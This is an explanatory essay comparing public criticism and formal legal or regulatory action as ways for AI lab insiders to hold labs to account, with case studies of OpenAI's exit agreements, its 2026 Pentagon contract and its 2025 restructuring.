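# Public criticism and formal action as ways for insiders to hold AI labs to account

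## The routes, who can use them, and what counts as a change

AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, make public promises about safety. They say they will test a model before releasing it, keep a nonprofit board in charge, or let outside evaluators look at their work. The people best placed to notice a broken promise are insiders, meaning present or former founders, directors, employees and major early donors. An insider can object through public criticism, such as an open letter, a disclosure to the press or a resignation statement. Public criticism has no legal force of its own. An insider can also take formal action, which invokes a legal or constitutional power through a step such as a lawsuit, a complaint to a regulator or a board vote. People disagree about which route works better. The useful way to judge is to ask what the organisation did differently afterwards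 and whether the route caused the change.

Suppose an engineer works at a lab whose published safety policy promises that outside testers will finish their report before any new model goes on sale. The launch is three weeks away, the testers have barely started, and the engineer's manager says the date won't change. The engineer can write to colleagues and collect signatures, call a reporter, report the matter to a regulator, go to court, or write to the board.

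In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The researchers deny dealing with outsiders beyond their job mandates. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says the company told him it had lost trust in him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Koch (2026), writing with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah in the commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, sides with the researchers and notes that OpenAI repeated its charge without offering further evidence. All three writers are advocates, which is a reason to discount their account somewhat, but nobody disputes the dismissals.

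### Five routes

An open letter is a public statement, usually with signatures and demands. Anyone can write one within days, and the signatories need not prove anything to a legal standard. The lab has no obligation to act on it and no deadline for replying. Its appeal is clearest where the law offers little help. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts their complaints that confidentiality agreements kept them quiet and that ordinary whistleblower laws protect only people who report lawbreaking, while the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

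A media campaign is a sustained effort to get press coverage through interviews, leaked documents or protests. Anyone with something a reporter wants to print can use this route, but they must convince an editor, who will usually want documents or a second source. A story can run within days or take months to check. It cannot compel a lab to act, but pressure from its readers, including customers, investors, legislators and other staff, can be enough. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement (a contract not to criticise the company), which put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI backed down in the face of media coverage, while the law gave him little protection.

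To sue, an insider needs standing, the legal right to bring that particular claim, and must file before the limitation period ends. They must then prove that the defendant owed a legal duty and broke it, which in most US civil cases means showing that this is more likely than not. Unlike a newspaper, a court can order the lab to hand over documents, award damages, forbid a transaction, and sometimes remove a director.

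Litigation is slow. U.S. Courts' *Table C-5* gives a median of 30.7 months from filing to the end of the case for federal civil cases that reached trial in the year to 30 September 2025. The median was 36.9 months in Northern California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and 42.3 months in Delaware. Only 1,462 of 355,243 cases, about four in a thousand, reached trial; the rest settled, failed or ended some other way, usually much sooner. These figures cover only federal courts, and many disputes over how a company governs itself go to state courts, which set their own schedules. In either system, an engineer with only three weeks would need a temporary injunction, an early order that preserves the current situation while the case proceeds.

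A regulator complaint refers the matter to a public authority. For the engineer, the relevant law is probably California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a developer with annual revenue above $500 million that trains models using more than a set amount of computing power must publish a safety framework and comply with it. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The published framework is therefore a binding commitment, meaning that someone outside the company can enforce it. Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalty, so the engineer can report a breach but then has to wait for the attorney general to act.

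The person reporting needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the company broke the law, and the attorney general has to prove it. SB 53's own protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or certain colleagues with authority to investigate or fix the problem, but not reports to newspapers.

Whether an employee is protected depends on what they report. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee is protected when they report a violation of the act. Only "covered employees", those responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents, are protected when they report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. To qualify, the danger must involve more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It is unclear how many staff the term "covered employees" includes,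 but it excludes contractors, who do a good deal of safety testing.

A complaint's effect depends on what the regulator chooses to do with it. LawAI finds that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when no one has broken the law, and that the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports, has no clear power to make them change course. SB 53 sets no deadline for acting on an employee's report. For comparison, the Delaware attorney general's review of OpenAI's planned restructuring took just over a year, from 9 October 2024 to 28 October 2025.

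Board action is a vote or an inquiry by the directors. They can cancel the launch, order an investigation or dismiss the chief executive, and they need only enough proof to persuade enough of them. They can also act very quickly. Under the default rules in Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, a majority of directors makes a quorum and a majority of those present decides, so on a board of nine, five can meet and three can carry a motion. The board can also act without meeting if every director consents in writing.

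The difficulty is reaching the board. An employee has no vote and may never have met a director. SB 53 helps a little by requiring large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for covered employees and share its reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a launch is three weeks away, a quarterly report could easily come too late.

### Who can remove whom

What these routes can achieve depends on the lab's legal form. In an ordinary corporation, the board manages the business and chooses the officers, such as the chief executive. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can generally remove any director, with or without cause. Directors cannot remove one another, and Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* discusses this rule through a 2010 Delaware case. The board normally dismisses officers. A company's founding certificate may give stockholders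 that power, but Hodgson Russ' *Gorman v. Salamone* describes a 2015 ruling that struck down a bylaw doing so. A board can therefore remove a founder as chief executive but not as a director, and a founder who holds most of the votes can then replace the board.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose. Its directors must balance that purpose against the stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company's conduct affects. They can be removed under the same rules as directors of an ordinary corporation, but the balancing duty gives them more freedom. Law360's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026) reports a Delaware decision that directors need not ignore the public benefit to get stockholders the highest price.

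Public benefit corporation status gives outsiders very little power to hold a lab to its public purpose. Under Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors owe no duty to the people the public purpose is meant to help, and only stockholders with at least 2% of the shares can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance profit with that purpose. In a privately held lab worth $100 billion, that is a $2 billion stake, but if the lab listed on a stock exchange, $2 million of stock would be enough. An employee with an ordinary equity grant might well hold $2 million of stock but has almost no chance of holding $2 billion.

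A charity, or nonprofit, has no owners. Its directors owe it a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act for the organisation and its purpose rather than for private interests. A state attorney general oversees it on the public's behalf. Some charities have voting members who elect the board, while in others the directors choose their own successors. *Turner v. Victoria* (Guerrero, 2023), a decision of California's supreme court, lists who may sue over a breach of charitable trust in that state: the charity itself or a member acting in its name, an officer, a director, a person with a property or contractual interest in the assets, and the attorney general or someone the attorney general authorises. The list does not include ordinary employees or donors who kept no legal interest in their gifts. A director may also ask a court to remove another director for fraud or gross abuse of authority.

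In that case, director Debra Turner sued her fellow directors in May 2017 and lost her seat that November when none of them nominated her again. In August 2023, more than six years after she sued, the court held only that she could continue her suit. It reasoned that directors could otherwise end a case against themselves by voting the plaintiff out. Shareholders lack this protection in a derivative suit, which is brought on the company's behalf and usually against its own leaders. In California, they generally have to keep their shares throughout the suit.

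OpenAI combines two of these forms, with a nonprofit overseeing a public benefit corporation. Under the terms in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), only the nonprofit can appoint the corporation's directors, and it can also remove them. On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only the mission, whereas directors of public benefit corporations usually balance it against other interests. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt the release of a model.

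Founders have been on both sides of these disputes. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, later sued both the company and Sam Altman, its chief executive and another co-founder. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Helping to start a lab gives a person knowledge and an audience, but it doesn't by itself give them standing or a vote.

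### Exit, voice and loyalty

Most writing on dissatisfied insiders starts from *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, a 1970 book by the economist Albert Hirschman. Exit means leaving, as when an employee quits or a customer buys elsewhere. Voice means agitating for change from within. Loyalty is the attachment that delays exit and so gives voice time to work. Hirschman later recalled that he had generally treated exit as requiring no sacrifice unless loyalty was present, and voice as typically taking time, effort and perhaps money.

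AI labs don't fit this neatly. Leaving could have cost Kokotajlo nearly $2 million, however loyal he was. Exit and voice also go together quite often. Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, reports that a former OpenAI safety lead called for "layers of redundancy" in the release of frontier models. A more recent reassessment, *Taking Voice Seriously*, argues that leaders respond to discontented members when leaving is easy or impossible, and that the trouble arises when it is possible but difficult. Its subject is public services, but lab employees with unvested shares seem to be in that middle position, because they can leave but would lose money, and management knows this.

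The bigger gap is that the scheme treats voice as one thing. It counts both a petition and a director's vote as voice, although management can ignore the petition but has to obey the vote. Voice backed by legal power works even when leaders remain unconvinced, and much of the disagreement about routes is about how often insiders can obtain that power.

### Grades of change

Organisations respond to criticism in very different ways, so a scale is useful. An invented example from the engineer's lab can illustrate each grade.

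| Grade | What the lab does |
|---|---|
| Statement only | The chief executive posts that outside testing is "core to who we are". The launch goes ahead on the planned date. |
| Change of procedure | The lab adopts a rule that the head of safety must sign off on every launch. Management can repeal the rule whenever it likes. |
| Change of a particular decision | The lab delays this one model by six weeks so that the testers can finish. |
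| Change in who holds power or in what the organisation is legally bound to do | The lab amends its charter so that a committee independent of management can block a release. |

The scale roughly measures how hard a change is to ignore or undo, not how much good it does. A six-week delay that uncovers a dangerous flaw could matter more than a committee that never uses its power. A single dispute can produce changes of several grades, and a change with a high grade on paper can prove weaker in practice.

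### Tests for cause

A change that follows a complaint may have had nothing to do with it. Timing is the most basic evidence of a link, since the change should come after the insider acted, and ideally soon after. The organisation's stated reason is some evidence, though leaders may want to deny that they gave in to pressure, or may want to appear responsive. Internal documents are better because people wrote them for other purposes, and sworn testimony is better because lying under oath is punishable. Other explanations also need checking, such as a competitor's launch, a demand from investors or a second campaign in the same month. The most persuasive evidence is a similar case in which nobody used the route. If a comparable lab made the same change without a complaint, the complaint probably had little effect. Such comparisons are rare because there are few leading labs and they watch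 each other closely.

OpenAI's restructuring illustrates these tests. The company first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the for-profit business, then announced in 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. The Delaware Department of Justice attributes the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by the attorneys general of Delaware and California. This is plausible because Delaware's review was already open, but a regulator has an interest in taking credit, and Musk's lawsuit and a public campaign against the plan were under way in the same period. The evidence of regulatory influence is clearer for the detailed commitments that came later, such as the safety committee's place within the nonprofit, because Delaware's attorney general made them a condition of not objecting to the deal.

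### Four positions

People who favour going public say it is fast, available to insiders who have no vote or legal standing, and effective on companies that need the goodwill of staff, customers and legislators. Those who prefer an outside authority answer that a lab can wait out bad press, while a court or regulator can obtain its documents and make it keep its promises. People who favour going to the board point out that directors already have the power to stop a launch or dismiss a chief executive, know the facts, and can act the same day. Advocates of combining routes think that publicity pushes authorities and directors to act, and that formal action then creates obligations the lab cannot quietly drop.

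## The case for going public

People who favour going public argue that outsiders can see little of what happens inside a lab. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) wrote that AI companies know a great deal about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, but have "only weak obligations" to share some of this with governments and none to share it with civil society. The signatories doubted that special governance structures would help, because the companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. They argued that until governments provide effective oversight, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold the companies accountable to the public. Of the 13 signatories, 11 came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, and six signed anonymously.

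Employees who organise letters also argue that going public helps staff coordinate. In February 2026 the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to accept military uses that Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, had refused. Staff at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", which accused the Pentagon of playing the companies off against each other. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) quotes the letter: "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand." A public count of signatures shows everyone, including management, how many employees agree, which someone who complains privately to a manager can't tell.

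Reporters who cover the labs tend to emphasize checking the labs' claims. When OpenAI described its Pentagon contract without releasing it, The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) called the contract "the only proof that matters". The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, so it isn't neutral, but the point doesn't depend on its neutrality.

### How publicity puts pressure on a lab

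When an insider publishes something that outsiders didn't know or couldn't prove, the story reaches people the lab depends on. Researchers are scarce and could be working for a competitor next month. Customers can switch to another chatbot in a minute. Legislators and business clients have to decide whether to believe what the lab tells them about safety. If enough of these people leave, cancel or start asking questions, management has to consider whether holding out would hurt the lab more than giving way.

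Going public doesn't require a vote, legal standing or proof that would satisfy a judge, so it can work in days, while a lawsuit that reaches trial usually takes years.

The same reasoning suggests that publicity should fail when the demand is very expensive to meet, such as cancelling the lab's main product, or when staff and customers have nowhere better to go. In those cases the lab will probably wait for the bad press to pass. Publicity should also fail to win the full demand when a small concession would quiet most of the critics, because management then has every reason to offer that instead. Sceptics think this happened in both of the main examples from AI labs.

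### OpenAI's exit agreements, May 2024

On 17 May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported on an agreement that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign. In the passage that Willison (2024) reproduced, Piper wrote that the agreement barred them from criticising the company "for the rest of their lives", and that even admitting it existed would break it. Anyone who declined to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity (the stake in the company they had already earned). For many people, that equity was probably worth millions of dollars.

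Altman replied on X the next day. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, a blog post that collects the exchange, quotes his assurance that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop". He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he hadn't known about it but should have.

On 22 May Vox published leaked documents that made this hard to believe. One set, dated 10 April 2023, established the holding company for OpenAI's equity and gave it broad powers over that equity. Business Insider reported that this set carried Altman's signature. Another document was a letter giving a departing employee 60 days to sign a release or lose any vested units. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, was one of the letter's signatories, according to the Vox passage that Hasnain quotes.

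Some people got much less than 60 days. In two cases that Piper reviewed, the termination papers expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer. Most former employees gave in. When one man refused and sought legal advice, the company stopped threatening to cancel his equity and instead told him that it could prevent him from selling it.

On Thursday 23 May, at the end of a six-day episode, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company also dropped the non-disparagement language from its exit paperwork and released former staff from the promises they had made, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual".

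The evidence that publicity caused this is good. The one rival explanation is that a fix may already have been on its way, since Kwon told employees that the team had noticed the provision about a month earlier. But he also acknowledged that the provision dated from 2019, and the company freed its former staff only after the second Vox story. Quartz quotes a spokesperson as saying "we're incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now". Whistleblowers also complained about the agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, but that complaint became public only in July.

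The first story produced an apology and a promise about equity, and the release came a day after reporters published the leaked documents. One case can't show that documents matter more than allegations, but it's much harder for an executive to deny knowing about a policy once his signature on it is public.

On the scale of change, Altman's apology was only a statement. Removing the clause from standard paperwork changed procedure, though OpenAI could reverse this for future leavers. Releasing former staff went further, because the company was giving up rights under contracts that people had already signed. That comes close to the top grade, a change in the organisation's legal obligations, though it is uncertain how firmly a message to former staff binds the company.

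The release did not cover people with mutual agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. They were probably senior people with enough bargaining power to negotiate their exits, and so perhaps had the most to tell. OpenAI also kept control over share sales, and because it is privately held, former staff can't sell their shares on a stock exchange. After the reversal, Saunders, a former OpenAI employee who signed the letter, complained in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* that the company still hadn't clarified whether it would bar its critics from ever selling.

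Sceptics can fairly call this a small concession, since it didn't lose OpenAI any revenue or delay any model. The company gave up only a threat that it says it never carried out.

The reply is that the threat worked without anyone carrying it out. Most people signed the agreements, which stayed secret for years. The "Right to Warn" letter, with 11 signatories from OpenAI, appeared on 4 June, twelve days after the company released former staff from the agreements. Some of them would presumably have signed the letter anyway, and Kokotajlo had never accepted the restriction. Still, a company that can no longer threaten its former staff with the loss of their savings should expect more criticism from them. The reply seems right in this case, because the concession made further criticism easier even though it cost the company little money.

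Anthropic is a useful comparison because it had similar clauses with less money at stake. In July 2024 users of LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with AI safety researchers, accused the company of making departing staff sign secret non-disparagement agreements. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, confirmed on the forum that the company had put such terms in its severance agreements by default, and in some employment contracts outside the US, but said it had never tied them to vested equity. Anthropic had begun removing the terms on 1 June.

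That date is about a week after OpenAI's reversal and a month before the LessWrong thread, so the thread can't have started the removal. The OpenAI scandal may have, since people at rival labs would probably have known about it. The thread did get Anthropic to make a public admission, let everyone who had signed talk about having done so, and promise not to enforce the agreements against anyone raising safety concerns. As at OpenAI, mutual agreements stayed in force.

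### What "Right to Warn" asked for

The signatories wanted AI companies to commit to four principles, which Saunders later explained with invented examples.

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that ban risk-related criticism, and will not punish critics through their vested pay.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. Saunders wanted reports to reach people outside the company at the same time as those inside. A phone line to a single director who can identify the caller would fail the test.
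3. It will support open criticism and let staff raise concerns in public, provided that they protect trade secrets. Saunders separates trade secrets, which would help a rival copy a system, from "confidential information", which can mean any nonpublic fact, including an embarrassing one.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. In Saunders' example, an employee reports a concern, hears nothing within the 30 days that company policy allows for a reply, and then tells a reporter as little confidential material as possible.

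In the fourth principle, the signatories conceded that once a trustworthy anonymous process exists, employees should try it before going public. So even in the best-known defence of public criticism at AI labs, publishing confidential material, the most drastic form of such criticism, is a fallback. Saunders explains why they wanted the fallback: "trust is a poor way to relate to any corporation."

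The labs adopted only parts of what the letter asked for. OpenAI had met most of the first principle before the letter appeared, so that change was due to the Vox stories. Anthropic met some of the first principle that summer. It also had an anonymous line for reporting breaches of its safety policy, but the reports went to a company officer or the board, and the second principle asks that they also reach regulators and independent experts. It is unclear whether Google DeepMind changed anything. California's SB 53 later met another part of the second principle by requiring an anonymous internal channel.

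The third and fourth principles would burden a lab much more, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have accepted them in full. The third was an attempt to settle in advance which conversations with outside safety organisations a lab should allow. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026, and one of them blames the dismissal on his conversations with such organisations, which shows how much room for dispute remains.

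### The Pentagon contract, February and March 2026

The second case concerns a customer contract. In July 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI each signed a deal worth up to $200 million to build AI prototypes for the US military (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the Pentagon's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth threatened to label the company a supply chain risk, meaning a danger to national security.

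"We Will Not Be Divided", an open letter whose organisers did not work for any AI company, asked the leaders of Google and OpenAI to hold the same two lines. By the evening of Thursday 26 February, more than 160 people from Google and 40 from OpenAI had signed. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* soon counted over 450 signatures, about half of them anonymous, and by 10 March Fortune (2026) put the number at nearly 900. These are small shares of the workforce, since Google's parent company had nearly 200,000 employees and OpenAI somewhat under 10,000.

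The signatories had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stand together, and on Friday 27 February Altman told staff that OpenAI would draw the same red lines as Anthropic. Hegseth announced the designation of Anthropic that day, and within hours OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal, taking Anthropic's place.

OpenAI argued that it had won the contract without giving up the limits. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions. The contract text on the same page is looser. It allows the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes" and forbids "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information.

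Critics quickly pointed out that US agencies can lawfully buy location records, browsing histories and similar data from commercial brokers. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Fortune (2026) that letting AI analyse such data in bulk could amount to mass surveillance without breaking any law. A contract that allowed every lawful use and restricted only the monitoring of "private information" might not prevent this.

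Staff and customers both reacted that weekend. Some users cancelled their ChatGPT accounts, and Anthropic's assistant, Claude, reached the top of Apple's App Store for the first time. Critics chalked graffiti outside OpenAI's offices. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI research scientist, posted that he didn't think "this deal was worth it". Nearly 500,000 people viewed the post, according to Nolan (2026) in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*. By 10 March, Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, had also left over the controversy.

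On Monday 2 March Altman announced additional language for OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. The first clause rules out "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. Under the second, the Pentagon understands this ban to cover deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with personal data bought commercially. Altman also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a further change to the contract. He admitted that the original announcement "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

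Here too there is a strong case that publicity caused the amendment. Sources told Axios' *Scoop* that Altman himself approached the Pentagon to rework the deal, and Altman explained publicly that "there was so much focus on this". In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026), a specialist in government procurement law, attributes the amendment to public backlash and not to any legal or governance review. It is much harder to say which part of the backlash was responsible, because the letter, the cancellations, the press coverage and the dissent on X all came within a few days of one another.

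### Whether the new wording can be enforced

Lawyers gave the amendment mixed reviews. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "a significant improvement over the previous language" on surveillance, but pointed out that it didn't address autonomous weapons. One clear improvement is that the new text mentions commercially acquired data, which the old text didn't.

Tillipman first questions the word "intentionally". Suppose an analyst asks the system to search purchased phone records for a foreign suspect's contacts, and the results include detailed profiles of several hundred Americans. The analyst could call the surveillance of Americans incidental, and this would be difficult to disprove because the contract extracts don't define "surveillance". Tillipman also worries about the opening phrase, "consistent with applicable laws", because the Pentagon interprets those laws first,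 and may be the only one to do so before it acts.

The public has less evidence for the promise about intelligence agencies, because OpenAI has described it but hasn't published a clause containing it. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, told The Intercept that he didn't believe the provision was in the contract. Carson co-founded a political group that receives some of its money from Anthropic, so he has a reason to be suspicious of OpenAI. Alan Rozenshtein, a former national security lawyer at the Justice Department, thought that only releasing the contract would settle the matter.

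OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms. Tillipman replies that by then the surveillance would already have happened. Much of the reporting suggests that these deals are "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the normal procurement rules. If so, OpenAI would have only the remedies it had negotiated, and the public doesn't know what those are.

OpenAI puts more weight on its "safety stack", the filters and monitoring it runs on its own cloud servers. Tillipman agrees that this may be the most meaningful protection, because software can block a request when someone makes it. But the published text doesn't settle whether OpenAI or the department prevails if the filters block something lawful. In his January memo, Hegseth told the department to use models without restrictions on lawful uses.

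Another weakness of the new clauses is that the employees and customers whose pressure produced them have no right to enforce them. If the Pentagon ignores the clauses' limits on what it may do, OpenAI is the party that can object. Some OpenAI staff wanted independent lawyers to read the whole contract and report back to concerned employees, which would at least have told them what their pressure had achieved.

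It is unclear whether the two sides signed the new language. When Altman announced it, Axios' sources said they had agreed on the text but not formally signed it, and no public confirmation of a signing seems to have followed. In September 2026 The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of military AI contracts, many of them heavily redacted, including one that reflects OpenAI's work on classified networks.

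Those papers also started an argument about an earlier amendment. One document contained a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning it would rarely turn down a military request. OpenAI says this was a draft and that it rejected the wording. Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that a government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then hours later told the outlet to disregard that. An employee who signed an open letter has little chance of finding out which text is in force if the government's own lawyer can't say.

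The amendment therefore counts as changing a particular decision if the parties signed it. Otherwise, it is little more than a statement. Google, whose staff supplied most of the early signatures, later agreed to let the military use its Gemini models, as Fortune (2026) reported.

The stronger complaint about this case is that OpenAI and the Pentagon chose the words of their own concession. Supporters of going public can answer that critics get more than one attempt. OpenAI published its first wording on a Saturday, critics found the gap in it, and by Monday new wording at least mentioned the problem. Few lawsuits change a contract that quickly. But another revision requires people to keep paying attention, and this one satisfied some of the people who had pushed for changes. Noam Brown, a prominent OpenAI researcher, publicly backed the new terms, although The Decoder's *After leaks and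 massive criticism, OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract* also quotes him as saying that the world "should not have to rely on trust in AI labs". Tillipman's criticisms appeared on 10 March, and OpenAI's page on the agreement lists no revision after 2 March.

The complaint has more force here than it did for the exit agreements. Former employees who received OpenAI's message in May 2024 could test it by criticising the company, but only the Pentagon and a few cleared OpenAI staff can see how the military uses a model on a classified network. The Intercept got its contract papers by suing the government under the Freedom of Information Act, six months after the open letter.

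## The case for going to an outside authority

People who favour going to an outside authority want a lab to make its promises to someone who can block a deal, or punish a breach years later when reporters have lost interest. Critics of OpenAI's restructuring could address their open letters to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, but critics of its later Pentagon contract had no such authority to turn to.

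Page Hedley, a former policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI, and the lawyer Tyler Whitmer were leading members of Not For Private Gain, the campaign that published *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). The campaign was pleased that the attorneys general had made most of the improvements compulsory, because OpenAI could not "disregard or dilute them without risking legal action". A second campaign, EyesOnOpenAI, brought together California nonprofits and asked the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets.

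### Why an attorney general can act

The people a charity exists to help usually can't enforce its purpose. Suppose a charity feeds the hungry in one city, and its directors sell its warehouse to a friend at half price. Thousands of people lose a little, but none of them owns the warehouse or has a contract with the charity. If the law let all of them sue, the charity might spend its donations on lawyers. States therefore make a public official responsible for enforcing the charity's purpose.

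The mission of OpenAI's nonprofit is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, and the Delaware Department of Justice accepts that OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity".

OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware but operates from San Francisco, so California's power over it has a different basis. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the state's agreement with OpenAI, cites a law that makes the attorney general responsible for supervising charities and protecting their assets. The law also covers out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets in California.

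Few insiders can sue over a breach of a charity's purpose, so a former OpenAI researcher who wanted to stop the restructuring had to persuade the attorney general of California or Delaware to act. Petitioning an attorney general requires no legal standing and little money, but the attorney general then decides what to ask for.

Officials also have their own aims. The California memorandum opens with several paragraphs about jobs, tax revenue and OpenAI's economic value to the state. Its first condition is that OpenAI keep its headquarters in California, which has no obvious benefit for humanity as a whole.

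An attorney general doesn't have to win a lawsuit to have an effect. OpenAI wanted to raise a great deal of money and eventually go public, and investors dislike buying shares in a company whose structure a court might later undo. It would have been expensive for OpenAI if an attorney general had just refused to promise not to object to its structure.

### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and launched a commercial subsidiary in 2019 to pay for its research. The nonprofit controlled the subsidiary, and a cap limited what investors could earn. With a hypothetical cap of ten times the investment, someone who put in $10 million could have received at most $100 million, and anything above that would have gone to the nonprofit.

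In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to end this arrangement, arguing that it needed far more capital and that investors wanted ordinary shares. A new public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would own a minority of the shares and hire staff for charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. The attorneys general would have had almost no way to use their power over charities to oversee a business the nonprofit no longer controlled.

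In April 2025 Hedley's campaign published an open letter asking both attorneys general to stop the plan. The signatories included former OpenAI employees, law professors and AI researchers. OpenAI replied that the change would strengthen its nonprofit and that rivals such as Anthropic were already public benefit corporations. The comparison with Anthropic doesn't answer the complaint, because Anthropic was never controlled by a charity whose beneficiaries could lose out.

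On 5 May OpenAI retreated and announced that the nonprofit would keep control. It still planned to abolish the profit caps, and on 12 May the campaign sent another letter raising concerns about the revised plan. Negotiations with the two states continued until late October. California signed its memorandum on 27 October, Delaware issued a statement of no objection, and OpenAI completed the deal on 28 October. By the campaign's count, the attorneys general had obtained 20 concessions.

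The table draws on the campaign's comparison of the three structures.

| | Structure from 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | The nonprofit manages the business | The nonprofit has only a minority shareholder's powers | The nonprofit alone appoints the corporation's directors; it can remove them, and so can a two-thirds vote of shareholders, within limits |
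| Duty to the mission | The mission comes before profit | Directors at best balance the mission against profit | Directors consider only the mission on safety and security, and balance it against profit on everything else |
| Power to halt releases | Yes, through control of the business | None | Yes, through the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion, or 9–19% | 26%, about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares if the value rises tenfold |
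| Governance of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | Not mentioned | No special right |
| Attorneys general's oversight | Yes | Almost none | Yes, over the nonprofit's powers and the 20 conditions |

Some of the other conditions give the safety committee information and help. Its chair cannot sit on the corporation's board but can attend all of that board's meetings, and must receive whatever safety information the directors receive. The corporation must lend the nonprofit staff and resources free of charge, and the nonprofit's board decides any disagreement between the two about how much it reasonably needs. The committee can also stop a release that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow.

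Other conditions keep the states involved. OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control or a weakening of its rights. The nonprofit pays for any experts the attorney general hires to review such a deal. Senior executives must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and the corporation must report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.

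### What the nonprofit lost

The campaign called the result a substantial improvement on the first plan, but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. It described the lost right to govern AGI as "a poignant loss". Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology used to exclude AGI, so OpenAI could have decided that selling AGI would be bad for humanity, but Microsoft's rights now include AGI. The campaign conceded that nonprofit control of AGI would have been hard to combine with a stock market listing.

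Abolishing the profit caps could cost the nonprofit more than any other change. Its 26% stake is worth far more than the old 2% if OpenAI becomes merely a very successful company, but the old right to everything above the caps might have been worth much more if OpenAI builds something that produces a large share of the world's income. OpenAI disclosed neither the caps nor the full terms of the nonprofit's new right to extra shares, so outsiders can't compare the two arrangements. The nonprofit gets those shares only if the company's value grows at least tenfold within 15 years, which gives it a financial reason not to delay a model.

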